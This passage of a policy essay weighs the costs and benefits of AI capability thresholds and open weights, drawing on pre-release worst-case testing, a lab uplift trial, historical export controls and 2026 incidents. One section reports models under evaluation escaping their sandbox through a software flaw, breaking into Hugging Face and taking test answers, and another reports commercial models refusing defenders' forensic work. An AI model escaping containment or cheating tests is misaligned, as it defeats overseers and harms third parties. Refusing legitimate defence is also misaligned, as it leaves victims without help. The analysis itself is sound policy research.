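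Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that were better at cyberattacks than the best existing open model. By its own account it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open model already scored higher than Moonshot's released version and lower than the version without the cuts. If every developer followed this rule, open models would stop getting better at hacking. But if one developer releases a more capable model, the rule lets all the others match it.

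### Testing the worst version of a model before publishing it

Filtering reduces what a model knows by an uncertain amount, so a developer also has to measure the danger that remains. Testing the model as released isn't enough, because users can alter it.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They removed the larger gpt-oss model's refusals and used OpenAI's own training methods to improve it at biology and hacking. They then compared it with three leading open models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold.

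The altered gpt-oss scored slightly above o3 on one of four internal biology tests and below it on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It was generally the best of the open models at biology, though often by a small margin. The extra training hardly improved its hacking, and none of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available. OpenAI released the model partly because of these results.

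Tests like this make waiting valuable in the decision example, because the developer learns the result while it can still decide not to publish. But Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

The results could err in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But an attacker with better data or tools could have gone further than they did. Because baselines move, they advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

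The tests also gave a discouraging result on filtering. OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving the material may leave a large model with enough to learn from. The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* removed far more, though with smaller models and different tests, so the two results don't contradict each other.

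### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

High scores on biology questions don't show that a model can help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models give such help, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

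The participants had a well-equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. They had to work out which methods and materials they needed. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. Together these represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

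Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the group with access to them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that access to the models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that the models reduce the chance of success.

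The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### How much a null result is worth

A trial can find no significant difference even when there is one, so its value depends on its statistical power, the chance that it would detect a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues designed their trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and so few people succeeded that they calculate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

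Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If the models had that effect, a trial of this size would miss it nearly two-thirds of the time.

Suppose someone thought before the trial that there was a 20% chance that the models double the odds, and otherwise have no effect. If they have no effect, a trial with the usual 5% error rate finds nothing 95% of the time. After a null result, the chance of a doubling should fall to

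0.2 × 0.64 / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 14%.

If the possible effect were a tripling, the chance would fall from 20% to about 7%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. The exact results are slightly more reassuring than this calculation, because the group with the models did a little worse than the group without them. A trial would need roughly 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

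The low success rate in both groups may be more informative than the difference between them. Of the 153 participants, 144 failed to complete the core tasks, although they had a laboratory and supplies. A real attacker would also have to obtain these and combine the separate skills into one project, but might have years instead of 156 hours. The average novice may also be the wrong person to study, because one unusually capable group could cause a catastrophe. If one person in fifty succeeded only because of a model, that would be one or two people in a group of 77, far too few for the study to detect.

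The models in the trial are also old. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, partway through the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. They note that systems built specifically for biology have since greatly reduced errors in analysing DNA sequences, the kind that held their participants back. They also say their result may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. A regulator shouldn't treat the trial's finding of no clear effect as a reason to loosen a threshold for newer models, such as the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI rates High in biology.

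Real-world experience has the same weakness. Years without catastrophic misuse of open models are some evidence that the models people have been using are safe, but much weaker evidence about models with new abilities. Özcan and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that this record should not count as evidence of safety.

A trial on the day of release also misses improvements made to an open-weight model after publication. Other people can train the model further or connect it to better tools, and users may learn to get more out of it. A trial would better inform a decision about publishing weights if it gave novices the best available tools and a version of the model that experts had already strengthened, as OpenAI strengthened gpt-oss. Even that trial could not include methods invented later, so a developer would need to leave a margin between the capability it measured and the level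 it considers dangerous.

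## Historical cases: limits on computers, encryption and supersonic flight

Governments set safety margins of this kind long before language models existed. The United States limited how powerful a computer its companies could sell abroad, how strong their exported encryption could be and how fast a civil aircraft could fly over land. It later moved to loosen all three limits, and in January 2026 it loosened one on AI chips. These cases offer evidence on why a government changes a limit, whether it can reverse the change, and what losses the old limit caused.

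### Computers and the test of controllability

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of powerful computers to communist countries, which might have used them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The policy worked well while only a few companies made these computers, and in small numbers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, found few cases in which those countries had secretly acquired and used Western supercomputers.

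By the 1990s the government was setting the threshold in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. An exporter calculated the figure from the computer's design and needed a licence if it exceeded the threshold. Like a count of training operations, MTOPS was convenient but only loosely related to danger, because it measured raw speed rather than how well a computer handled a particular task. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace how the threshold rose for sales to countries such as China and Russia.

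| Date | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The 1992 threshold had to rise somewhat. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an unchanged threshold would eventually have covered every home computer sold abroad.

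The early limits also cost some sales. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, reported on a $10 million supercomputer that Cray had built for the Indian Institute of Science. American officials argued for two years over how to keep India from using it for nuclear weapons, until India gave up on the deal. Because the design was by then 11 years old, Cray couldn't find another buyer and used the machine to test spare parts.

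Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for choosing a threshold. A limit makes sense only if some important military task needs a powerful computer, a country of concern has the skill to attempt that task, and the government can control the computers involved. They turned this into two numbers. The lower bound is the performance below which the government can't control computers with the resources it has. It depends on how small the machines are, how easily owners can upgrade them, how many are in use and how many dealers sell them. The upper bound is the performance required by the least demanding military task above that level. A workable threshold has to satisfy

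lower bound ≤ threshold ≤ upper bound.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000, and a group of operational tasks, such as battlefield surveillance, began at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore passed the test. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. Both groups of tasks would then be possible on computers whose export nobody could control, and a threshold would be useful only if it protected more demanding tasks. They recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year, because officials tended to postpone reviews until industry forced one.

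Loosening a threshold because the technology can no longer be controlled is different from loosening it because the technology has become less dangerous. A 5,000-MTOPS computer is just as useful to a weapons designer whether or not the government can keep track of it. If the government can't, the rule no longer delays anyone, which bears on the fifth premise of the asymmetry argument and not on how severe the harm would be.

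### Evidence for the increases

In January 1996 the government raised the threshold for civilian buyers in China and Russia to 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the study's range. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the study lacked evidence for its main claim. Goodman and colleagues had assumed that computers become uncontrollable after two years on open sale. They never calculated what better tracking would cost, and their estimates of the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from non-US manufacturers without restrictions.

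The government did no threat assessment before the change. The Department of Energy completed a study of nuclear programmes two and a half years later, and concluded that powerful computers would help China's programme the most, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. Scientists at the department's laboratories had collected relevant information before 1996, but the officials who revised the threshold did not use it.

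The looser rules cut the number of computer export licences from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997 and left exporters to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems computer ended up at a Chinese military institute in Changsha.

The government partly undid both mistakes. China returned the Sun computer in November 1997, and after two years of negotiation Russia moved the IBM machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A government can sometimes get a computer back because it is a single object in one place, whereas Meta could not get LLaMA back. Recovering a computer does not undo the calculations its owner has already done with it.

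Congress tightened the rule again by requiring exporters, from 1998, to give notice of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. Officials then had ten days to object. The requirement applied only to new sales. The same law required officials to inspect the computers after delivery, but China controlled the schedule, and by January 2002 about 700 inspections had yet to be done. An inspection could confirm only where a computer was, not how its owner used it.

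The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 is the hardest to defend. The government justified it by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available within months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten manufacturers the government had named was making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Department of Commerce had not done its own formal study of foreign supply. Defense officials told the auditors that the new level was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the US Defense Department's computing needs.

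A rough calculation also suggests that the threshold had risen more than it needed to in order to keep up with the lower bound. If the lower bound had kept growing at the pace Goodman and colleagues projected, it would have been just under 30,000 MTOPS in early 2002, less than a sixth of the 190,000 threshold. The true figure may have been higher, because they expected the bound to exceed 16,000 by 2000 without saying by how much. America's partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum where 33 countries coordinated such controls, still had their threshold at 28,000.

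GAO called the increase in the limit premature, and waiting would have done very little harm. In 2001 companies applied for 16 licences to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved 15, including six for China. The limit was working as a review rather than a ban. Another year under it would have meant some paperwork for manufacturers, and would have shown whether the new servers arrived. These are close to the conditions in which option value favours waiting.

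The government's best reply was that a country could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had called the controls ineffective partly for this reason. Two years later, GAO put more weight on how difficult clusters are to run, and cited a Defense Department analysis finding that clusters do not match a single powerful machine. The two positions are compatible if clusters are good enough for some tasks but not others. Commey makes a similar distinction for AI, where a model may be an adequate substitute when the task is finding software flaws but not when it is carrying out an intrusion on its own. A regulator who calls a capability uncontrollable should therefore specify which use she means.

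In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a better measure, weighted teraflops, and set the threshold at 0.75. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), officials again could not document how they had chosen the threshold. Since 2002 they had licensed 29 computers under extensive conditions, and 28 of these would not have needed a licence under the new threshold.

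The Defense Department responded that computers last three to six years on average, so many of those already exported were becoming obsolete. If so, a mistake in exporting hardware partly corrects itself once sales stop. GAO objected that a computer that is obsolete in the United States may still have military uses elsewhere. Published weights lack even this limited protection because they don't wear out.

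### Encryption that was weak on purpose

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper who finds no flaw in the method has to try keys one by one, and each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible 40-bit keys and 2^88 times as many 128-bit keys, which is far too many for anyone to search. In the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption only if its keys were short enough for intelligence agencies to break. The usual limit was 40 bits for ordinary ciphers and 512 bits for the public-key methods used to set up a connection, which need longer keys for the same security.

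Software was much harder to stop at a border than a supercomputer. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. The Department of Justice investigated him for three years, according to FEE, a free-market advocacy group. It closed the case in 1996 without charging him, and by then no court could have recalled the program. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the dispute, describes the controls of the early 1990s as increasingly ineffective at stopping the spread of cryptography.

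In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would allow encryption exports with keys of any length, with some exceptions, and the new rules followed in January 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes years of lobbying by industry and privacy groups, and bills in Congress to promote the strongest encryption. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call the change the result of a long struggle that industry believed it had won. The government therefore loosened the rules mainly because of commercial pressure and the difficulty of control, although foreign messages had not become less valuable to intelligence agencies.

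The government could not in practice have undone its 2000 decision, since strong encryption would have remained in products all over the world. But much of the irreversible spread had already happened under the old rule, so the government gave up less than it seemed to.

One harm from the old limit became clear only 15 years later. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method that both support. To comply with the export rules, the designers of the web's security protocols had included deliberately weak "export-grade" methods alongside the strong ones. By 2015 browsers no longer requested the weak methods. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that experts also believed almost no servers still offered them.

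In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which works in three steps:

1. An attacker positioned between the browser and the server alters the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade encryption.
2. The server sends a weak 512-bit key, and because of a bug, many browsers accept it although they never asked for one.
3. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or change what passes between the two.

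Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export-grade keys. The share soon fell to 6.5% as operators disabled support for them.

A second attack, Logjam, used a similar trick against Diffie–Hellman key exchange, another way of agreeing on a key. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, not only in particular browsers. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. The method relies on a large prime number, and about 92% of the vulnerable sites used one of two primes. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. The original designers had meant keys of this size to be breakable only by the National Security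 Agency, but two decades later a group of academics could break them.

Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, concludes that the export rules directly harmed people who were using modern encryption. This is strong evidence against the third premise, that the costs of restriction disappear once a limit loosens. But the scans measured how many servers were open to attack, not how many people lost money or secrets. Website operators share the blame, since they could have switched off the weak methods at any time after 2000.

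The damage also came as much from the rule's design as from how long it lasted. The rule led companies to build a weakness into products that everyone used, and every extra year meant more software with that weakness. A rule that led developers to sell deliberately weakened security tools might leave similar weaknesses behind, but one that only delays the publication of a model's weights would not.

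### Five decades without supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a boom that people can hear along its whole route. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over US land without special permission. The rule addressed noise by limiting speed, so it applied to quiet supersonic aircraft as well as loud ones.

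In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to replace the ban with a noise standard, arguing that advances in engineering had made supersonic flight over land practical. The company Boom had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound that January without an audible boom reaching the ground. But NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft built partly to study how people respond to a quieter boom, first flew in October, four months after the order.

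Acting before that evidence arrived was less risky than it would be for a dangerous AI model, which can be copied and passed on. If people find the noise intolerable, the government can restore the limit and the noise will stop, although airlines and manufacturers would lose money they had invested and would probably fight the decision.

Whether the lost decades are recoverable is a harder question. Suppose that lifting a ban starts the same stream of benefits that would otherwise have started T years earlier. With a discount rate r, the delay destroys a share

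1 − e^(−rT)

of the original value. At 3% a year, a one-year delay costs about 3%, a five-year delay 14% and a fifty-year delay 78%. The loss is bounded, as the asymmetry argument requires, but after fifty years it is most of what there was to lose. People who would have flown in the 1980s get nothing back when the ban ends.

This calculation assumes that the ban was what held the technology back, which is doubtful. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban. The Anglo-French Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and could legally fly supersonic over the Atlantic, but only 14 ever entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. Concorde used a lot of fuel per passenger. Supersonic flights between New York and Los Angeles would have enlarged the market, but nobody knows whether it would have been large enough to sustain supersonic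 airliners.

The ban may also have slowed the discovery that it was unnecessary, because manufacturers had little reason to develop quieter supersonic aircraft while all supersonic flight was illegal on the most valuable American routes. Gans's argument about learning by doing applies well to this case, since the harm was moderate and reversible. A noise limit in 1973 would have protected people on the ground and rewarded manufacturers that could meet it.

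### AI chips for China

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the rules as intended to limit the development of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, without unduly interfering with trade. Like the old computer rules, they use a score, calculated from a chip's speed and the number of bits in each operation. Exporters needed a licence for chips scoring 4,800 or more, and the government's default was to refuse one for China.

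A rule of January 2026 removed that presumption for chips that score below 21,000 and fall under a limit on memory speed. Officials now judge licence applications for these chips case by case. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so it qualifies. The exporter has to show that American customers will not go short, keep shipments to China to at most half the volume sold in the United States, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips. The government kept the score at which a company needs a licence the same, but loosened the treatment of some chips above it.

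When President Trump announced the policy in December 2025, he cited American jobs and the country's lead in AI, and said that the government would receive 25% of the proceeds. Supporters added that refusing to sell the chips would push Chinese developers towards Huawei's. As with computers in 2002, these reasons concern commerce and substitutes, and don't depend on the chips having become less useful for weapons or surveillance.

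Few of the chips reached China at first, because the Chinese government was reluctant to let them in. In late February, Nvidia reported that American officials had approved small quantities for Chinese customers but that it had not yet earned any revenue from these chips. Loosening a limit doesn't guarantee that a technology will spread, because the buyer's government may keep it out.

The United States can stop issuing licences at any time, and chips that have already arrived will age as the supercomputers did. But the export can no longer be reversed once a developer has used the chips to train a model and published its weights, because withdrawing the chips will not bring the model back.

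### What four cases can support

Published AI weights are much more like PGP, the encryption software, than like a Cray supercomputer. This supports the first premise of the asymmetry argument. It also strengthens the objection that the technology can't be controlled, because encryption software spread despite the limits on it years before the government gave them up. The computer cases show that officials can raise this objection too early. It is more persuasive when they have checked who can get a substitute, for which task and how soon, than when they have relied on the industry's claims.

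The downsides of keeping limits in place varied too much to support a general rule. Reviewing 16 licence applications a year was a small burden, but the encryption limits left flaws that outlasted them, and the ban on supersonic speeds may have delayed progress by decades. Neither the encryption limits nor the speed ban was well matched to the harm it was meant to prevent.

Four cases from one country are a small sample, and hindsight affects which ones people remember. The government eventually chose to loosen all four limits, which makes restriction look more excessive than it may usually be. A list of limits still in force, such as those on material for nuclear weapons, would give a different impression.

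Some of the harm may also be secret. The Washington Examiner's *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?*, a commentary from the time, disputed an official's boast that finding the Changsha computer proved the safeguards worked, because officials found it only after congressional committees asked them to investigate. GAO cites a 2001 government assessment that powerful computers can replace visible weapons tests and factory work with calculation, so the harm from exporting them can be hard to see. The benefits of restriction are just as hard to see, because nobody can identify a weapon that a country failed to build for lack of a computer. The absence of a known disaster after 2002 is therefore only weak evidence that the increase to 190,000 MTOPS was safe.

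## Measured costs of holding a threshold too long

The costs of restriction are easier to study than its benefits, because researchers can at least ask what a delayed product would have done. Their answers bear on the asymmetry argument's third premise, that the costs of holding a threshold are bounded and society can recover them after loosening it.

Some losses from holding a threshold too long are temporary, while others are permanent. A firm that gets a useful tool a year late loses a year of profit from it, but has the tool from then on. The loss is permanent when a patient dies whom a restricted treatment would have saved, or when attackers break in through a flaw that a restricted model would have found in time to patch. Customers who can't use one company's product may also switch permanently to another's. That hurts the first company, but it hurts society only if the new supplier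 is worse or less careful. The supersonic ban mostly delayed gains, while the weak export ciphers did lasting damage. People may also lose respect for a rule they find absurd, but showing that requires a different kind of evidence.

### Golden Rice in India

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of going blind. Scientists had a prototype in 1999, but no country had approved the rice by 2013. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated what the delay had cost India.

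They measured the loss in years of healthy life, counting early deaths and time spent ill, and used the pessimistic scenario from earlier research on the rice. At a discount rate of 3%, introducing it in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million years, compared with 4.14 million if it were introduced in 2012. The ten-year delay therefore lost about 1.42 million years of healthy life, or 2.04 million without discounting.

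That is 26% of the total, the same share that the formula for the supersonic ban gives for a ten-year delay at this rate. The loss is bounded, but most of it cannot be recovered. Wesseler and Zilberman class about 74% of the health benefits as irreversible, mainly because they come from preventing blindness and the deaths of young children, which later approval cannot reverse.

They also used an option-value model to ask what could have made the delay look reasonable. Their government fears that the rice will impose a permanent cost G. There is a probability q that the fear will prove unfounded, and the news arrives at a yearly rate h. With r as the discount rate and V as the value of the rice before subtracting G, the government should approve it at once only if

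G < V × [r + (1 − q)h] / (r + h).

Wesseler and Zilberman put V at $2.76 billion, valuing a year of healthy life at only $500. They set q at one half and h at 0.1, so the news takes ten years on average to arrive. The right-hand side is then $1.70 billion, or $199 million a year over a decade. If no news could ever arrive, only a feared cost above $2.76 billion would justify refusing.

The $199 million is the smallest cost the government would have had to fear for this rule to explain the delay. It does not measure what India lost or any real danger from the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman attribute the fear largely to pressure from campaigners.

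The estimate of lost years depends heavily on the assumption that farmers could have started planting in 2002. Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* reports research by Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who concluded in 2016 that the rice still wasn't ready. It had done poorly in test plots in the Philippines, where the leading work was under way, and its breeders had not asked the Philippine regulator for approval. Protesters had destroyed one of many plots in 2013. According to The Ecologist's *Golden rice*, seeds reached the main breeding institute in 2001, and more than 14 years later the best varieties still yielded less than the same rice without the added trait. Stone and Glover also doubted whether badly undernourished children could convert the rice's beta-carotene into vitamin A.

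Regulation may have caused some of the slow breeding. Wesseler and Zilberman point out that regulators wanted breeders to remove certain marker genes, which is slow work. But the estimated loss depends heavily on when the rice would have been ready. If that was 2009, the same method gives a loss up to 2012 of about 0.38 million years, roughly a quarter of the published figure. Estimates of the lives lost to an AI threshold also depend on when the benefits would have arrived, because a model that could help design a drug does not produce an approved drug on the day of its release.

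### How strict drug approval should be

Drug regulators also risk both approving a drug that doesn't work and rejecting one that does. The usual statistical standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, whatever disease the drug is meant to treat. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked what the standard would be if regulators minimised the total expected harm to patients.

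Let c₁ be the harm per patient from approving a useless drug with side effects, and c₂ the harm per patient from rejecting an effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug, using American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. For c₂ they used the severity of the disease,

c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease),

with each quantity measured over one year. They assumed that a drug is as likely to work as not before the trial. They then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm, including the harm to patients who must wait while a larger trial runs.

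| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

By this measure, the 2.5% standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer. The final version of the work, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

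The model implies a simple rule for the end of a trial. The regulator should approve the drug if the chance that it works is above

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂),

which is 9% for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer. The same rule applies to a capability threshold when there is nothing left to learn, and gives the 25% limit on the chance of inadequate defences in the earlier worked example.

A commentary on a BMJ blog objects that a looser standard would let more ineffective drugs onto the market. How many more depends on the share of tested drugs that work, which the method assumes is half. If that is right, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved at the 27.9% error rate would be ineffective. If only one tested drug in ten works, about 72% would be. The method would then recommend a stricter standard, but the regulator would first have to know that most tested drugs don't work. The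 method's single value for side effects is also crude, since some drugs are much more toxic than others.

The case for leniency in severe diseases doesn't apply directly to AI. A dying patient who takes a useless drug bears most of the harm herself and may think the risk worthwhile, and the regulator can later withdraw the drug. But most victims of a published model's misuse would never have chosen to use the model, and nobody can withdraw the weights. The objection to a uniform standard does apply, because a compute threshold that treats every use of a model alike will probably be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others.

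### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented cost of AI safeguards to a defender comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a program for installing software packages. OpenAI (2026) found that the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in this program, reached a machine with internet access, and then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face.

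Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers, and that the intruder collected login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. The models obtained test answers from Hugging Face's production database.

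Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company's team then had to work out what the intruder had touched from a log of more than 17,000 events, many of them dead ends. The team first tried leading commercial models through their providers' servers. The models refused much of the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

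The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, so the sensitive data never left Hugging Face. The model helped them reconstruct the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours rather than the usual days. Hugging Face did not yet know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI announced whose they were on 21 July, and has since given Hugging Face access to its own models through a programme for trusted defenders.

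The incident is strong evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate defenders just when delay does the most harm. A process for granting exemptions is little use to a team that discovers during an attack that it needs an exemption. Rob Lee of the training organisation SANS, who co-wrote a review of the incident, and Hugging Face both advise companies to test a capable open model before they need it.

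Hugging Face doesn't say how long its team spent on the commercial models before switching to an open one, so the delay caused by the refusals is unknown. The days saved came from using AI at all, not from using an open model. The company had hardware and expert staff ready. A hospital with neither might have had to do the analysis by hand, so a typical defender could lose much more time.

The incident does not show that providers should remove their safeguards, and Hugging Face explicitly rejects that conclusion. The attacking models were running without their usual protections, so the attack illustrates what those protections are meant to prevent. The incident is better evidence against restricting open weights. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model in AISI's July comparison, and a rule that kept it private for that reason would have taken away the team's fallback. A weaker open model might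 have been good enough to read logs, which is easier than breaking into a network, but that is a guess.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

A month earlier, a government restriction had cut off many defenders at once. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to comply with American export controls. The controls covered foreign nationals, but Gadget Review's *Cybersecurity Experts Revolt Against AI Ban That ‘Helps Attackers More Than Defenders’* reports that Anthropic shut both models off for everyone instead of trying to check who its users were. Until then, Anthropic had offered Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations in 15 countries. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) quotes.

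Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restriction. They argued that losing the models hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). A source in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that blunt restrictions could slow patching, split teams that include foreign staff and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

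These are predictions by people who know the work well but also want the tools. Measuring the harm would require comparing how quickly the affected organisations patched flaws before, during and after the suspension, and counting the break-ins through flaws they would otherwise have fixed. Without that data, nobody can say how much of the harm was work done three weeks late and how much was permanent.

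The effects on market position could outlast both episodes. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. A company that follows Hugging Face's advice will install an open model, learn to use it and perhaps keep it after the hosted models become available again. Today that model may well be Chinese. Loosening the restriction won't necessarily bring the customer back, though the customer may be better off with the open model.

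### What compliance costs

Most rules for frontier models require much less than a suspension. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report by John Bailey, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, whereas the Center for Data Innovation complains of a compliance tax. No government, developer or independent researcher seems to have published an estimate of what these laws cost a company.

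The burden of compliance probably depends heavily on a company's size. Suppose compliance takes ten employees at $400,000 each, or $4 million a year. That equals 2% of the training budget of a developer that spends $200 million a year on training, and 40% for one that spends $10 million. The extra cost is smaller for companies that already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Developers can stop paying once the threshold rises above their models, but the change won't help a firm that has closed or never started.

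### Resilience instead of restriction

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They are replying to Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release.

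Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary a measure is by how far it acts on undemonstrated harms, burdens people other than the wrongdoers and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They expect extraordinary measures to escalate. AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and rivals match the best models within months, so a government determined to stop the spread would have to control open weights and then hosted access too. If a cheaper training method got around the controls, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

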